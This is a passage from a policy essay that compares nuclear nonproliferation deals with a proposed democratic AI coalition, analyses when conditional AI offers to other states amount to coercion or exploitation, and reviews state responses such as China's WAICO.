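| Dismantling of the old reactors | Complete when the new ones were | Never happened |

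North Korea's first concession was quick and easy to check. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that inspectors were monitoring the freeze about a month after the signing. American technicians also began sealing some 8,000 used fuel rods in cans so that nobody could extract the plutonium unnoticed. The Arms Control Association's *'Canning,' Fuel Deliveries On Track in North Korea* reports that the technicians had finished more than 95% of this work by the end of 1997.

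The United States found its side harder to deliver because it had promised money that others controlled. In his *Letter of Assurances* (1994), President Clinton pledged "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil, but the money had to come from Congress, and the opposition won control of Congress less than three weeks later. The United States, South Korea and Japan founded a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), in 1995 to deliver the reactors and the oil. The two Asian allies were to pay most of the cost of the reactors.

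KEDO was short of money from the start. By the end of 1997 it had borrowed more than a third of the $120 million it had spent on oil, and that year's deliveries finished nearly two months late, partly because North Korea's ports were poor. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), testimony for the same audit office, Gary Jones reported that KEDO had delivered 1.9 million tons of oil by July 1999, for about $222 million. North Korea said it was storing some of the oil because it could not rely on the next shipment.

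The State Department thought that North Korea might have used 5% of the oil for unauthorised purposes. KEDO's meters often failed because the electricity supply was erratic, and nobody monitored the oil in storage or on its way to the power plants. But heavy fuel oil has few uses besides heating and electricity, so even a poor choice of power plants would have done little to help North Korea's army. The negotiators had chosen a benefit that was hard to misuse, so imperfect monitoring was tolerable.

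### How the deal collapsed

Workers broke ground for the reactors in August 1997 and poured the first concrete five years later. *KEDO Pours Concrete for North Korean Nuclear Reactor* (Kerr 2002) reported that KEDO did not then expect to finish the first reactor before 2008. The delay caused an argument about inspections. The IAEA needed three to four years to establish how much plutonium North Korea had made, so Washington wanted inspections to start at once. North Korea had agreed to full inspections only when a "significant portion" of the project was complete, and it refused to start early. Each side had a reasonable case, because the agreement tied the inspections to progress on the reactors and the reactors were late.

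Politics in Washington had also changed. In June 2001 President George W. Bush called for "improved implementation" of the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). In January 2002 he named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". In March he declined to certify that North Korea was complying but let the funding continue.

In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told North Korean officials that the United States knew about their secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another way to make a bomb. Kelly said they admitted it the next day. But according to Kerr's *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea* (2002), North Korean officials told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that they had only claimed to be "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons. They accused the United States of breaking its promises. A leaked Pentagon review from earlier that year had listed North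 Korea as a possible nuclear target, even though Washington had promised a formal assurance against nuclear attack.

KEDO announced on 14 November that it would stop its oil shipments. It also slowed work on the reactors to a minimum to put pressure on North Korea, which a paper published by Brookings calls an "invisible slowdown". In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. It restarted its old reactor and later claimed to have extracted the plutonium from the canned fuel rods. KEDO says it suspended the reactor project in December 2003 and ended it in May 2006. Kerr's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* adds that South Korea had to pay to wind it up, while KEDO and North Korea each demanded compensation. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

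### Who broke the Agreed Framework

One common explanation for the collapse is that North Korea planned to cheat all along and used the deal to buy time. The other is that it cheated only after the United States had failed to deliver the reactors and better relations on time.

Christopher Lawrence's *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) argues that both explanations mistake the purpose of the reactors. If North Korea had only wanted electricity, coal or oil plants would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to its grid. It insisted on light-water reactors even though it could not fuel or run them without constant foreign help. Lawrence argues that the reactors were meant to create this dependence, because neither the United States nor North Korea could trust a written promise of lasting peace, and a huge joint project would give each of them something to lose. Robert Gallucci,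 who led the American negotiators, told Lawrence that the aim was to "hardwire us all in". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes a similar point about the large investment and long construction time.

This explains the choice of reactors better than the idea of a bribe does. It is less certain that faster construction would have saved the deal. Lawrence writes that the secret enrichment began when the reactors fell behind schedule, which fits the theory, but a government that wanted insurance against American hostility might have started anyway. The reactors also could not bind anyone during the years when the deal was most fragile, because a half-built reactor produces no electricity and creates no dependence.

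North Korea's conduct was a serious breach, but the agreement's drafting made it easier. The freeze covered named plutonium facilities and had no inspections that could find a hidden enrichment plant. The text dealt with enrichment only indirectly, by requiring North Korea to take steps to implement an earlier declaration with South Korea that ruled it out. An AI agreement that limited large training runs at declared data centres would have the same gap if a state could reach the frontier by distilling another country's model.

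The order of the exchanges had mixed effects. The two enemies could sign because both put off their largest concessions. But North Korea kept its reactors, and the fuel rods stayed in the country, so when the deal failed, it could resume making plutonium within months, while the United States had lost only some oil and money. The freeze had still stopped North Korea's known plutonium production for eight years, and the country never finished the two larger reactors it had been building in 1994. For a leader that mainly wants to gain time, that was a lot to get for a few hundred million dollars of oil.

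### The exemption for India

India got a better deal than North Korea, which had joined the NPT and then left it. India had never joined, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In July 2005 President Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would seek to open civilian nuclear trade with India. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection, tighten its export controls and continue its voluntary pause in testing. It did not have to limit its arsenal or open the other eight reactors to inspection.

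The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its rules in September 2008 after heavy American lobbying. India then bought uranium from several countries, which relieved a serious fuel shortage at its power stations. American companies gained much less. They had still not built a reactor in India by 2025, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to damages claims after an accident.

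The bargain has held because India gave up little and because both governments wanted a closer partnership as China grew stronger. Supporters could fairly say that India was never going to disarm, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting hardly any. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. States that had given up the bomb partly for access to nuclear trade could see that India now had both the bomb and the trade. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one, but China kept building reactors there.

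A leader in AI that asks for both restraint and allegiance would face the same temptation to drop the demand for restraint when a valuable ally refuses it. That may be sensible in a single case, but every other recipient would learn that the condition is negotiable for those with enough to offer.

### Libya and Ukraine

Libya gave up a programme that was still far from producing a bomb. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi renounced nuclear and chemical weapons. Libya handed over its centrifuges and a bomb design early the next year. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, so Gaddafi received the main benefits on offer.

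Those benefits did not include an American commitment to keep Gaddafi in power. In 2011 a NATO-led coalition bombed Libyan government forces under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians during an uprising, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Western governments could say that they had broken no promise and were responding to his attacks on his own people. North Korean officials have cited Libya ever since as a reason to keep their weapons. A rival asked to stop developing AI might reason the same way, even if the coalition delivered all the promised chips on time.

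When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine could not have used the warheads immediately because Moscow controlled the launch codes, but it might have taken control with time and money. It sent the last of them to Russia in 1996. In return, it received fuel for its nuclear power stations and American money for dismantling missiles. Stafford and Trager consider civilian nuclear help an important reason Ukraine agreed.

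Ukraine also received the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. American officials chose the word "assurances" over "guarantees" to avoid a duty to defend Ukraine. The signatories had to seek help from the UN Security Council only if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Otherwise, they had to consult one another if questions arose. Russia, which has a veto in the Council, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

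The leading states delivered the material benefits to both countries, which they could exchange for warheads or equipment within a few years. Each country's safety depended on how stronger states would behave decades later, after it had given up its leverage. The theory of the commitment problem predicts this pattern, though there are only two cases.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. The separation was never complete, since enrichment plants can serve both purposes and reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. But a supplier could sell a reactor and its fuel without selling the means to turn either into a weapon. A general AI model has no comparable dividing line, because a model that can help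 a hospital find flaws in its software can also help an attacker find them.

Inspectors can also count fissile material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and any that goes missing leaves a shortfall in the store, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched. This is why Scher and colleagues would have inspectors count chips instead. Chips are a reasonable substitute, but the number needed for a given capability falls much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

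Governments ran the programmes that produced the first bombs and reactors, and kept tight control of the technology when companies began to sell it. An American president can promise another country nuclear fuel from government stocks, but the government has no comparable stock of frontier models, which belong to private companies.

The civilian benefits of nuclear power and AI also differ in value. Nuclear power turned out to be expensive, and many countries lost little by doing without it. AI could be useful in almost every industry, so access to it is a much stronger inducement. This broad usefulness also makes restraint harder to define, because a country that wants better AI for its factories and hospitals has good commercial reasons to do research that would bring it closer to the frontier.

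The largest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is the balance of power. By the time the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and neither could use the treaty to dominate its rival. Stafford and Trager point out that once a country can destroy its enemy, more warheads add little, so a nuclear race can eventually stop. They expect extra capability to remain valuable for longer in AI. A state that renounces the most advanced AI today also cannot know what it is giving up, whereas negotiators in the 1960s knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

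The NPT also never required a superpower to give up its programme. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and kept its weapons, and China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, could join as a recognised nuclear state. The treaty is therefore a precedent for an offer that two rival leaders might make jointly to everyone else, but a poor one for the entente strategy's offer to China, which would have to accept a position like that of a non-nuclear state.

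In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered its main rival, the Soviet Union, a deal known as the Baruch Plan. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. Soviet leaders wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not give up their veto over penalties. They rejected the plan and tested their own bomb three years later.

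## Whether the offer is coercive

Governments that receive an AI offer may one day face a leader as dominant as the United States was when it proposed the Baruch Plan. If they see the offer as a threat rather than a bargain and sign under pressure, they are likely to leave once the pressure eases. Amodei also wants the coalition to stand for democratic values, and recruiting members by intimidation would fit poorly with that aim.

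### How a threat differs from an offer

Most of the modern debate goes back to Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969). On his account, roughly, one person coerces another by announcing a bad consequence for some action, which the other believes and avoids the action partly because of. Threats and offers can both take the form "I will do this if you do that, and not otherwise", so the wording alone doesn't show which one a proposal is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company.

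The usual test compares what happens if the recipient refuses with a baseline, which is the situation used to judge whether the proposal makes the recipient better or worse off. A robber is making a threat because someone who refuses gets hurt, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their wallets. A travel agent is making an offer because someone who refuses goes without a holiday, as they would have anyway.

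Some proposals combine an offer with a threat. The philosopher Hillel Steiner named these "throffers" in the 1970s. For example, a gangster might offer a man £100 to commit a murder and threaten to kill him if he refuses.

In this illustration, a state would have 30 if nobody proposed anything:

| Proposal | If the state accepts | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 50 | 30 |
| Threat | 25 | 5 |
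| Throffer | 40 | 20 |

Steiner observed that the strength of a proposal depends on how much better off a state is accepting than refusing, a gap of 20 in every row. An offer can therefore influence a state as much as a threat can, but a state can turn down an offer and be no worse off.

### Which baseline to use

Nozick's best-known example shows why the choice of baseline matters. A slave owner beats his slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a disagreeable task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen, because the owner has no right to beat anyone.

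In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant favour as well. Judged against the normal course of events, this is a threat, even if morally the dealer ought not to sell drugs at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, the normal course of events or the morally required one. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the normal one, in which the dose costs only $20.

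In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer used two tests that rely more on morality. A proposal is a threat if the person making it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right. It coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. A threatened beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though it wouldn't excuse murder.

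On a moral baseline, whether a proposal is coercive depends on what the state has a right to, so two governments can accept all the facts about an AI offer and still disagree about whether it is a threat because they disagree about rights. In the table above, if the state had a right to 45, the proposal in the top row would be a throffer, because refusing would leave the state with only 30.

### Offers that coerce

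In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) tried to explain the slave case without appealing to rights. He argued that an offer is coercive if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from starting in a better position. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island, and then offers him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. The island's other factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

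A monopoly can be coercive for the same reason. Zimmerman is inclined to say that someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick man an outrageous price has coerced him. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin, the same price would be exploitative but not coercive.

Intentions may also matter. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who each bring a serious charge and later offer a plea bargain. One brought the charge because he believed he could prove it. The other knew his case was weak and brought the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal, and only his offer seems coercive.

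Other philosophers pay more attention to the balance of power. Joan McGregor argues that a stronger party can coerce a weaker one if the weaker party has no alternative and the stronger party controls whether it suffers a serious harm. On her view, it doesn't matter who caused the weakness. Many more AI offers would then be coercive, especially offers to poor countries.

### Four versions of an AI offer

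Suppose the coalition gives its members cheap AI models and medicines, and other countries can still buy whatever they could buy before. This is an offer by the standard of what normally happens, because a country that refuses loses nothing it had. It is a threat only if outsiders had a right to those benefits without joining. In practice, the coalition could not leave outsiders entirely unaffected. If one clothing exporter joined and its factories became much more productive, a neighbour that stayed out would lose customers to it. But companies often lose customers to better-equipped competitors, and hardly anyone accuses the equipment supplier of coercion.

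The leader might instead take chips that anyone could buy and reserve them for members. A country that refuses is then worse off than before, so this is a threat, like the dealer's new demand. Zimmerman borrows an exception from Harry Frankfurt. A shop that raises its prices isn't threatening its customers if they can get a better price elsewhere. Reserving American chips would therefore be less coercive if other countries could buy equally good ones from Huawei.

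The diffusion rule of 2025 capped many countries' chip purchases and then offered to double the cap for governments that aligned with Washington. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil rights and gradually returns them as rewards. Access to chips is much less important than civil rights, but in both cases the recipient has to earn back something it used to have.

American constitutional law treats taking away existing benefits as more coercive than refusing new ones. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it considered a law that expanded Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and under which states that refused the expansion could lose all their existing Medicaid money. Chief Justice Roberts called this "a gun to the head", and the Court ruled that Congress could withhold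 only the new money. Foreign countries have no such protection, but a coalition could adopt the same rule for chips, withholding additional chips from countries that refuse its offer without cutting their existing supply.

What counts as normal also changes over time. After five years of members-only sales, no outsider would expect to buy the chips, and the same proposal would look like an offer. A leader could turn its threat into an offer just by waiting, which is a good reason not to rely on this baseline alone.

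If the coalition combines its offer of benefits with military superiority over states that refuse, whether the offer is coercive depends largely on how the coalition might use its forces. Every country has a right not to be attacked, so a hint that the coalition might attack makes the proposal a throffer on either baseline. A purely defensive build-up is harder to judge. It makes a refusing state less secure by weakening its deterrent, but no state has a right to military parity.

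The remaining version of the offer forbids members to join a rival's framework, as in the State Department's draft letter of August 2026. Lazarus (2026), in *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race*, quotes the letter's reasoning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Qi and Yin (2026) call the demand coercive in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. For a country that already belongs to both groups, such as Kazakhstan, the demand is a threat compared with what normally happens, because the country would lose one of its memberships.

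It is harder to show that Washington would violate anyone's rights. Countries may choose their partners, but the United States has the same right, and exclusive arrangements are common. Members of the European Union, for example, can't sign their own trade agreements with outsiders. The condition would probably also fail Wertheimer's other test for coercion at present, because Pax Silica's benefits are still small enough for most members to do without. That would change if Washington also cut off chips or military protection.

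A leader can pursue the same goal by giving other countries a better deal. The American AI Exports Program is also meant to keep countries from turning to China, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), but a country that declines its packages loses nothing.

| Version | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what the state has a right to |
|---|---|---|
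| Benefits for members, no change for others | Offer | Offer, unless outsiders had a right to the benefits |
| Chips formerly on general sale, now only for members | Threat, unless other suppliers are as good | Threat only if a contract or treaty promised the sales |
| Benefits for members, military superiority over those who refuse | Throffer | Throffer if the coalition might attack, otherwise an offer |
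| No membership for states in a rival's framework | Threat to members that belong to both, offer to newcomers | Offer, unless the leader also punishes refusal in other ways |

On Zimmerman's account, any of these proposals could be coercive, depending on why the recipient has no better alternative. American companies design the best AI chips, which doesn't in itself prevent others from competing. But the US government has also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking machines, and its export rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A country that can't build or buy good chips because of these restrictions is more like the customer of the man who cornered the penicillin market.

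So far, the United States has a reasonable defence against the charge of coercion, because it aimed the strictest controls at China's military and didn't adopt them to make Brazil or Kenya easier to bargain with. It would lose this defence if it extended the controls to harmless countries to have something to offer them.

### Why the entente strategy is a throffer

The 2024 strategy is mostly an offer to countries that might support the coalition, but for adversaries it combines Amodei's "carrot" with his "stick". An adversary that accepted would get the benefits, while one that refused would have fewer partners and a stronger enemy because of the coalition's plan. This makes the proposal a throffer (an offer combined with a threat) when judged against what normally happens.

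The offer might even be a plain threat. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the benefits as a "sweetener" to stop autocracies from competing, after which democracies would use AI to defeat the autocracies' censorship. If Chinese leaders expected this, they might consider themselves worse off whether they accepted or refused, which would make the proposal a threat by Steiner's definition.

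The philosopher Robert Stevens would still call it a throffer, which for him is any proposal that makes accepting more appealing and refusing less appealing. In his example, a man must swap his cow for a handful of beans or die. The man would rather keep his cow than do either, but the beans make giving it up a little more attractive, and the death threat makes keeping it much less attractive.

The June 2026 restatement fits this definition almost word for word. Amodei wants to make joining the coalition "more and more attractive" and staying outside it "less and less attractive". This time the pressure applies to every outsider, including neutral countries that have never threatened anyone.

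Supporters could reply that the coalition would only be arming itself and choosing its trading partners, as any group of states is entitled to do. Judged against a moral baseline, the offer would not be a threat unless the coalition also hinted at an attack.

Defenders of the strategy could also admit that it is coercive and argue that the coercion is justified. In *Coercion*, Kiener gives the example of a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot. Some philosophers call this coercion, but hardly anyone thinks it wrong. If the coalition really would prevent permanent AI-powered tyranny, a good deal of pressure might be justified. But a police officer answers to a court, whereas the coalition would judge its own case. It would also be hard to defend putting the same pressure on a peaceful country that only wanted to buy from both sides.

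### Whether other countries have a claim to AI's benefits

Judged against a moral baseline, withholding a benefit is a threat if the recipient had a right to it. Some people compare AI with the minerals of the deep seabed, which the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the "common heritage of mankind". Companies may mine them under that treaty but must share some of the proceeds through an international authority. Developers train AI models on centuries of writing by people all over the world, so perhaps everyone has a claim to part of the result.

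The comparison with seabed minerals is weak in one respect, because nobody made the minerals, while companies did a great deal of work to make the models. A novelist doesn't owe royalties to everyone who helped shape the language. States also had to agree by treaty to share the seabed, and rich countries resisted. The original terms would have required mining companies to transfer technology to poorer countries, but a 1994 agreement removed this duty.

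Many people have contributed to AI more directly, by writing the books and websites in the training data or by labelling images and rating answers for low pay in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), the nineteenth-century writer Thomas Hodgskin argued that workers have a natural right to the full product of their labour. Engineers and chipmakers could make the same claim, so a data worker would be entitled to at most a share of the product.

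Claims over the books and labelling work used to build AI models are mainly claims by individuals against companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and the money was for copyright holders rather than their governments. A coalition that gave the Kenyan government cheap access to a model would not settle what a company owed the Kenyans who had labelled its data.

The strongest claim is based on risk, because people in every country could suffer from an engineered disease or a runaway AI system, although most of them have no say in whether companies build the technology. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that national leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. On this view, leaders may put their own citizens first only if their strategies respect limits on catastrophic and irreversible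 risk.

If this is right, the leader owes other countries some protection even if they don't join its coalition. For example, it should warn them about dangerous models and help them fix the software flaws that its models can exploit. A leader that made this help conditional would be like a factory that warns its neighbours about a poisonous leak only if they support its planning application. But this argument doesn't show that the leader owes anyone its best chips.

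The case against these claims begins with the argument that AI companies may sell their models to whomever they like, because they bought the chips and electricity and hired the staff to make them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick accepted one limit on this kind of argument, which is that the owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, because his ownership leaves others worse off. But he thought a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials can refuse to sell it, since everyone else is free to make it too.

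An AI company resembles the drug researcher as long as others can get the materials. The more a government restricts chips and chipmaking machines, the more the company resembles the man with the water hole. A government that stops a willing company from selling also can't appeal to the company's property rights. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers, but the US government cut them off.

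Governments therefore rely more on the right to choose their partners. No state has to arm a possible enemy, and advanced chips and model weights have obvious military uses. This is a good reason to withhold chips from a hostile government, but it does little to justify withholding a malaria vaccine from its people.

Other nations therefore have a strong claim to protection from AI's dangers and a weak claim to frontier chips or weights. Their claim to medicines and ordinary model access falls in between. A coalition that takes these claims seriously can attach conditions to its best technology, but shouldn't attach them to protection from risks that its own companies create.

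### Unfair offers

A deal can be free of coercion and still be exploitative, meaning that one side takes unfair advantage of the other's weakness, even though both may gain. Suppose access to a model costs the leader 10 to provide and is worth 100 to a poor country. Both are better off at any price between 10 and 100, whether the country provides money, minerals or diplomatic support in return. If the leader is the only supplier and charges 95, it gains 85 and the country gains 5. If another supplier sold an equally good model for 40, the leader couldn't charge more than that.

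In *Venditio* (1695), John Locke argued that the just price is the local market price, so a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a well-fed one. But he thought it would be wrong to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. By this standard, the leader may charge everyone more when chips are scarce, but may not use one government's debt crisis to demand a special concession from it.

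Locke's test is hard to apply to AI because what the leader asks for, such as a vote at the United Nations, often has no market price. One rough check is whether the leader asks more of weak countries than of strong ones for the same benefit. If Kenya had to give up its Chinese data centres to get a subscription that Germany could buy without any such condition, Kenya would have good grounds for complaint.

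A lower price might not be enough, either. According to *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, most philosophers who write about exploitation think it is wrong because it divides the gains unfairly, but Nicholas Vrousalis thinks it is wrong because it involves domination. On his view, a generous deal could still be exploitative if the leader benefited from its power over a country that couldn't manage without it. The remedy would be to make the country less dependent, for instance by helping it run open-weight models on its own hardware.

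Competition gives recipients some protection. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 38 members, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, so many governments have an alternative to the coalition. A ban on joining both groups would weaken this protection, because the coalition could later demand more from a country that had given up its alternative. That country would also find it harder to show that it had been exploited, since it had agreed to the ban.

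### What international law forbids

Under Article 52 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter (FCDO 1980). Article 51 covers threats against a state's representative, such as a threat to a negotiator's family. The Convention has been in force since 1980 and has 116 parties. The United States has never ratified it, but lawyers widely regard the rule on force as customary law that binds every state.

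If the coalition got a signature by threatening an unlawful attack, the treaty would have no legal force. The coalition's having a stronger army would not by itself make the treaty void. Under Article 69, the state that gave in could ask the coalition to restore the earlier situation as far as possible. The coalition couldn't make the same demand, because it did the coercing, so it would have no right under this rule to get its chips back. But even with a legal ruling in its favour, the other state couldn't quickly rebuild a research programme it had closed.

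Proving the case would also take time. A state normally has to give at least three months' notice before it treats a treaty as void. If the other side objects and the two sides can't settle the dispute within a year, either may start conciliation, but the conciliators can only make recommendations.

Economic pressure is much less clearly unlawful. At the conference that drafted the Convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the rule on force to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would make many ordinary treaties uncertain. As a compromise, the conference adopted the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*. It condemns the use of "pressure in any form, whether military, political, or economic" by one state to coerce another in making a treaty. But the declaration is part of the conference's Final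 Act, not the Convention, and doesn't make any treaty void. It also doesn't define the line between hard bargaining and coercion.

Later law has left the boundary unclear. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to force another to give up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States hadn't breached the general rule against intervention by ending aid to Nicaragua, cutting its sugar quota by 90% and imposing a trade embargo. The embargo did, however, breach a treaty between the two countries. A leader that cuts off chips may therefore face more legal risk from its existing trade agreements than from any general ban on economic coercion.

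Some recipients have also made their own rules on coercion. Since the end of 2023, a law has let the EU retaliate when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to interfere in the EU's decisions. A threat to stop chip sales unless the EU left a Chinese-led body might well fall under this law.

The rule on void treaties would hardly affect Pax Silica, because its declaration isn't binding and members can leave at will. The rule would matter much more for a binding agreement to close frontier labs, which a weaker state might sign out of fear of the coalition's military power.

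### Changes that would make an offer less coercive

- Attach conditions only to new benefits. Countries that refuse should still be able to buy what they could buy before, unless there is a specific security reason to stop the sales.
- Give every country basic protection without conditions, including warnings about dangerous models and help against the attacks they make possible.
- Promise in writing not to attack or threaten states that refuse, and negotiate military matters separately.
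- Restrict particular risks, such as passing restricted chips to a rival, without banning members from the rival's organisations or from buying its ordinary products.
- Publish one set of terms and ask the same of every country for the same benefit.
- Let members leave after reasonable notice, and help them keep essential services running while they find another supplier.

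## How recipient states judge the offers

No government has yet had to respond to the full entente offer, a share of frontier AI in return for firm commitments, but governments have responded to smaller offers. Their signatures, purchases and votes are better evidence of how they judge these offers than their speeches, since nearly all of them say they want both partnership and independence.

### Votes and surveys

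In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI. The United States opposed the panel as an overreach by the UN, and only Paraguay voted with it. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China. A government can evidently join the US-led supply-chain coalition and still want the UN to have a role in AI.

The UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote in 2024, an American one on safe and trustworthy systems and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build capacity. The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution. But neither resolution is binding, so governments gave up very little by supporting them.

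Surveys suggest that many people would rather not choose a side. Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and business people in South-East Asia which power their region should align with if it had to pick one. In 2024, 50.5% chose China, and in 2025, 52.3% chose the United States. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of the public in 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

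Pew found more trust in the United States than in its rival, but most people in a typical country did not trust either of them. That would make an exclusive deal with either one hard for a government to defend at home. Neither survey asked about giving up one partner in return for AI benefits.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

A government that rejects a US offer can join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38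 founding members, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 WAICO signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa, but no member of the G7 or the EU. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also absent. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026), in The Astana Times, also names Qatar and Egypt as signatories, but neither is on SESEC's list. Qatar signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, so if it had also joined WAICO, Kazakhstan would not be the only country in both groups.

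China promises to help developing countries most of all. According to the German broadcaster DW, President Xi Jinping said that AI should not create "new historical injustices" and promised poorer countries fair access to training and support. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building members' capacity, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these priorities specifies an amount of money, a number of chips or a delivery date.

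The conditions are light. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, found that the founding agreement opens membership to every state and sets no criteria, although the Council, made up of all members, must approve each application. Members pay an annual contribution, which the Council can adjust to what a country can afford. The Council decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. Members must give at least a year's notice to leave. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Magliveras mentions no requirement that members limit their AI development or avoid American technology.

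Joining WAICO therefore demands little of a state, but it is not yet clear what members will get. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China was the first to ratify. Its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Magliveras warns that an organisation with only a few active members would hardly be multilateral. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending, and asks whether members will shape its standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

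### Beijing's own power to withhold

China's offer has the same weakness as America's, because Beijing could also cut off foreign access. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes meetings between the Commerce Ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials had discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

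Chinese and American officials have similar worries. Two of Reuters' sources said Beijing feared Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed not releasing the most sensitive models publicly or restricting them to domestic use. But about ten days after the Reuters report, a Chinese official promised to give the world high-performance open-source models, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The two positions are compatible if China releases good models but keeps its best ones, which is roughly what a cautious American government might do.

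A recipient should therefore estimate p, the chance that a promise is kept, for China as well as for the United States. Unlike Washington in June, China has not suddenly cut off all foreigners from a leading model, so its record on this point is better. But it has restricted exports of critical minerals in its trade dispute with the United States, so foreign governments already know it will use its control of a supply chain to put pressure on other countries.

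### How much a country can get for nothing

Open-weight models are the only alternative a country can use without joining anything. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models. He put the best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

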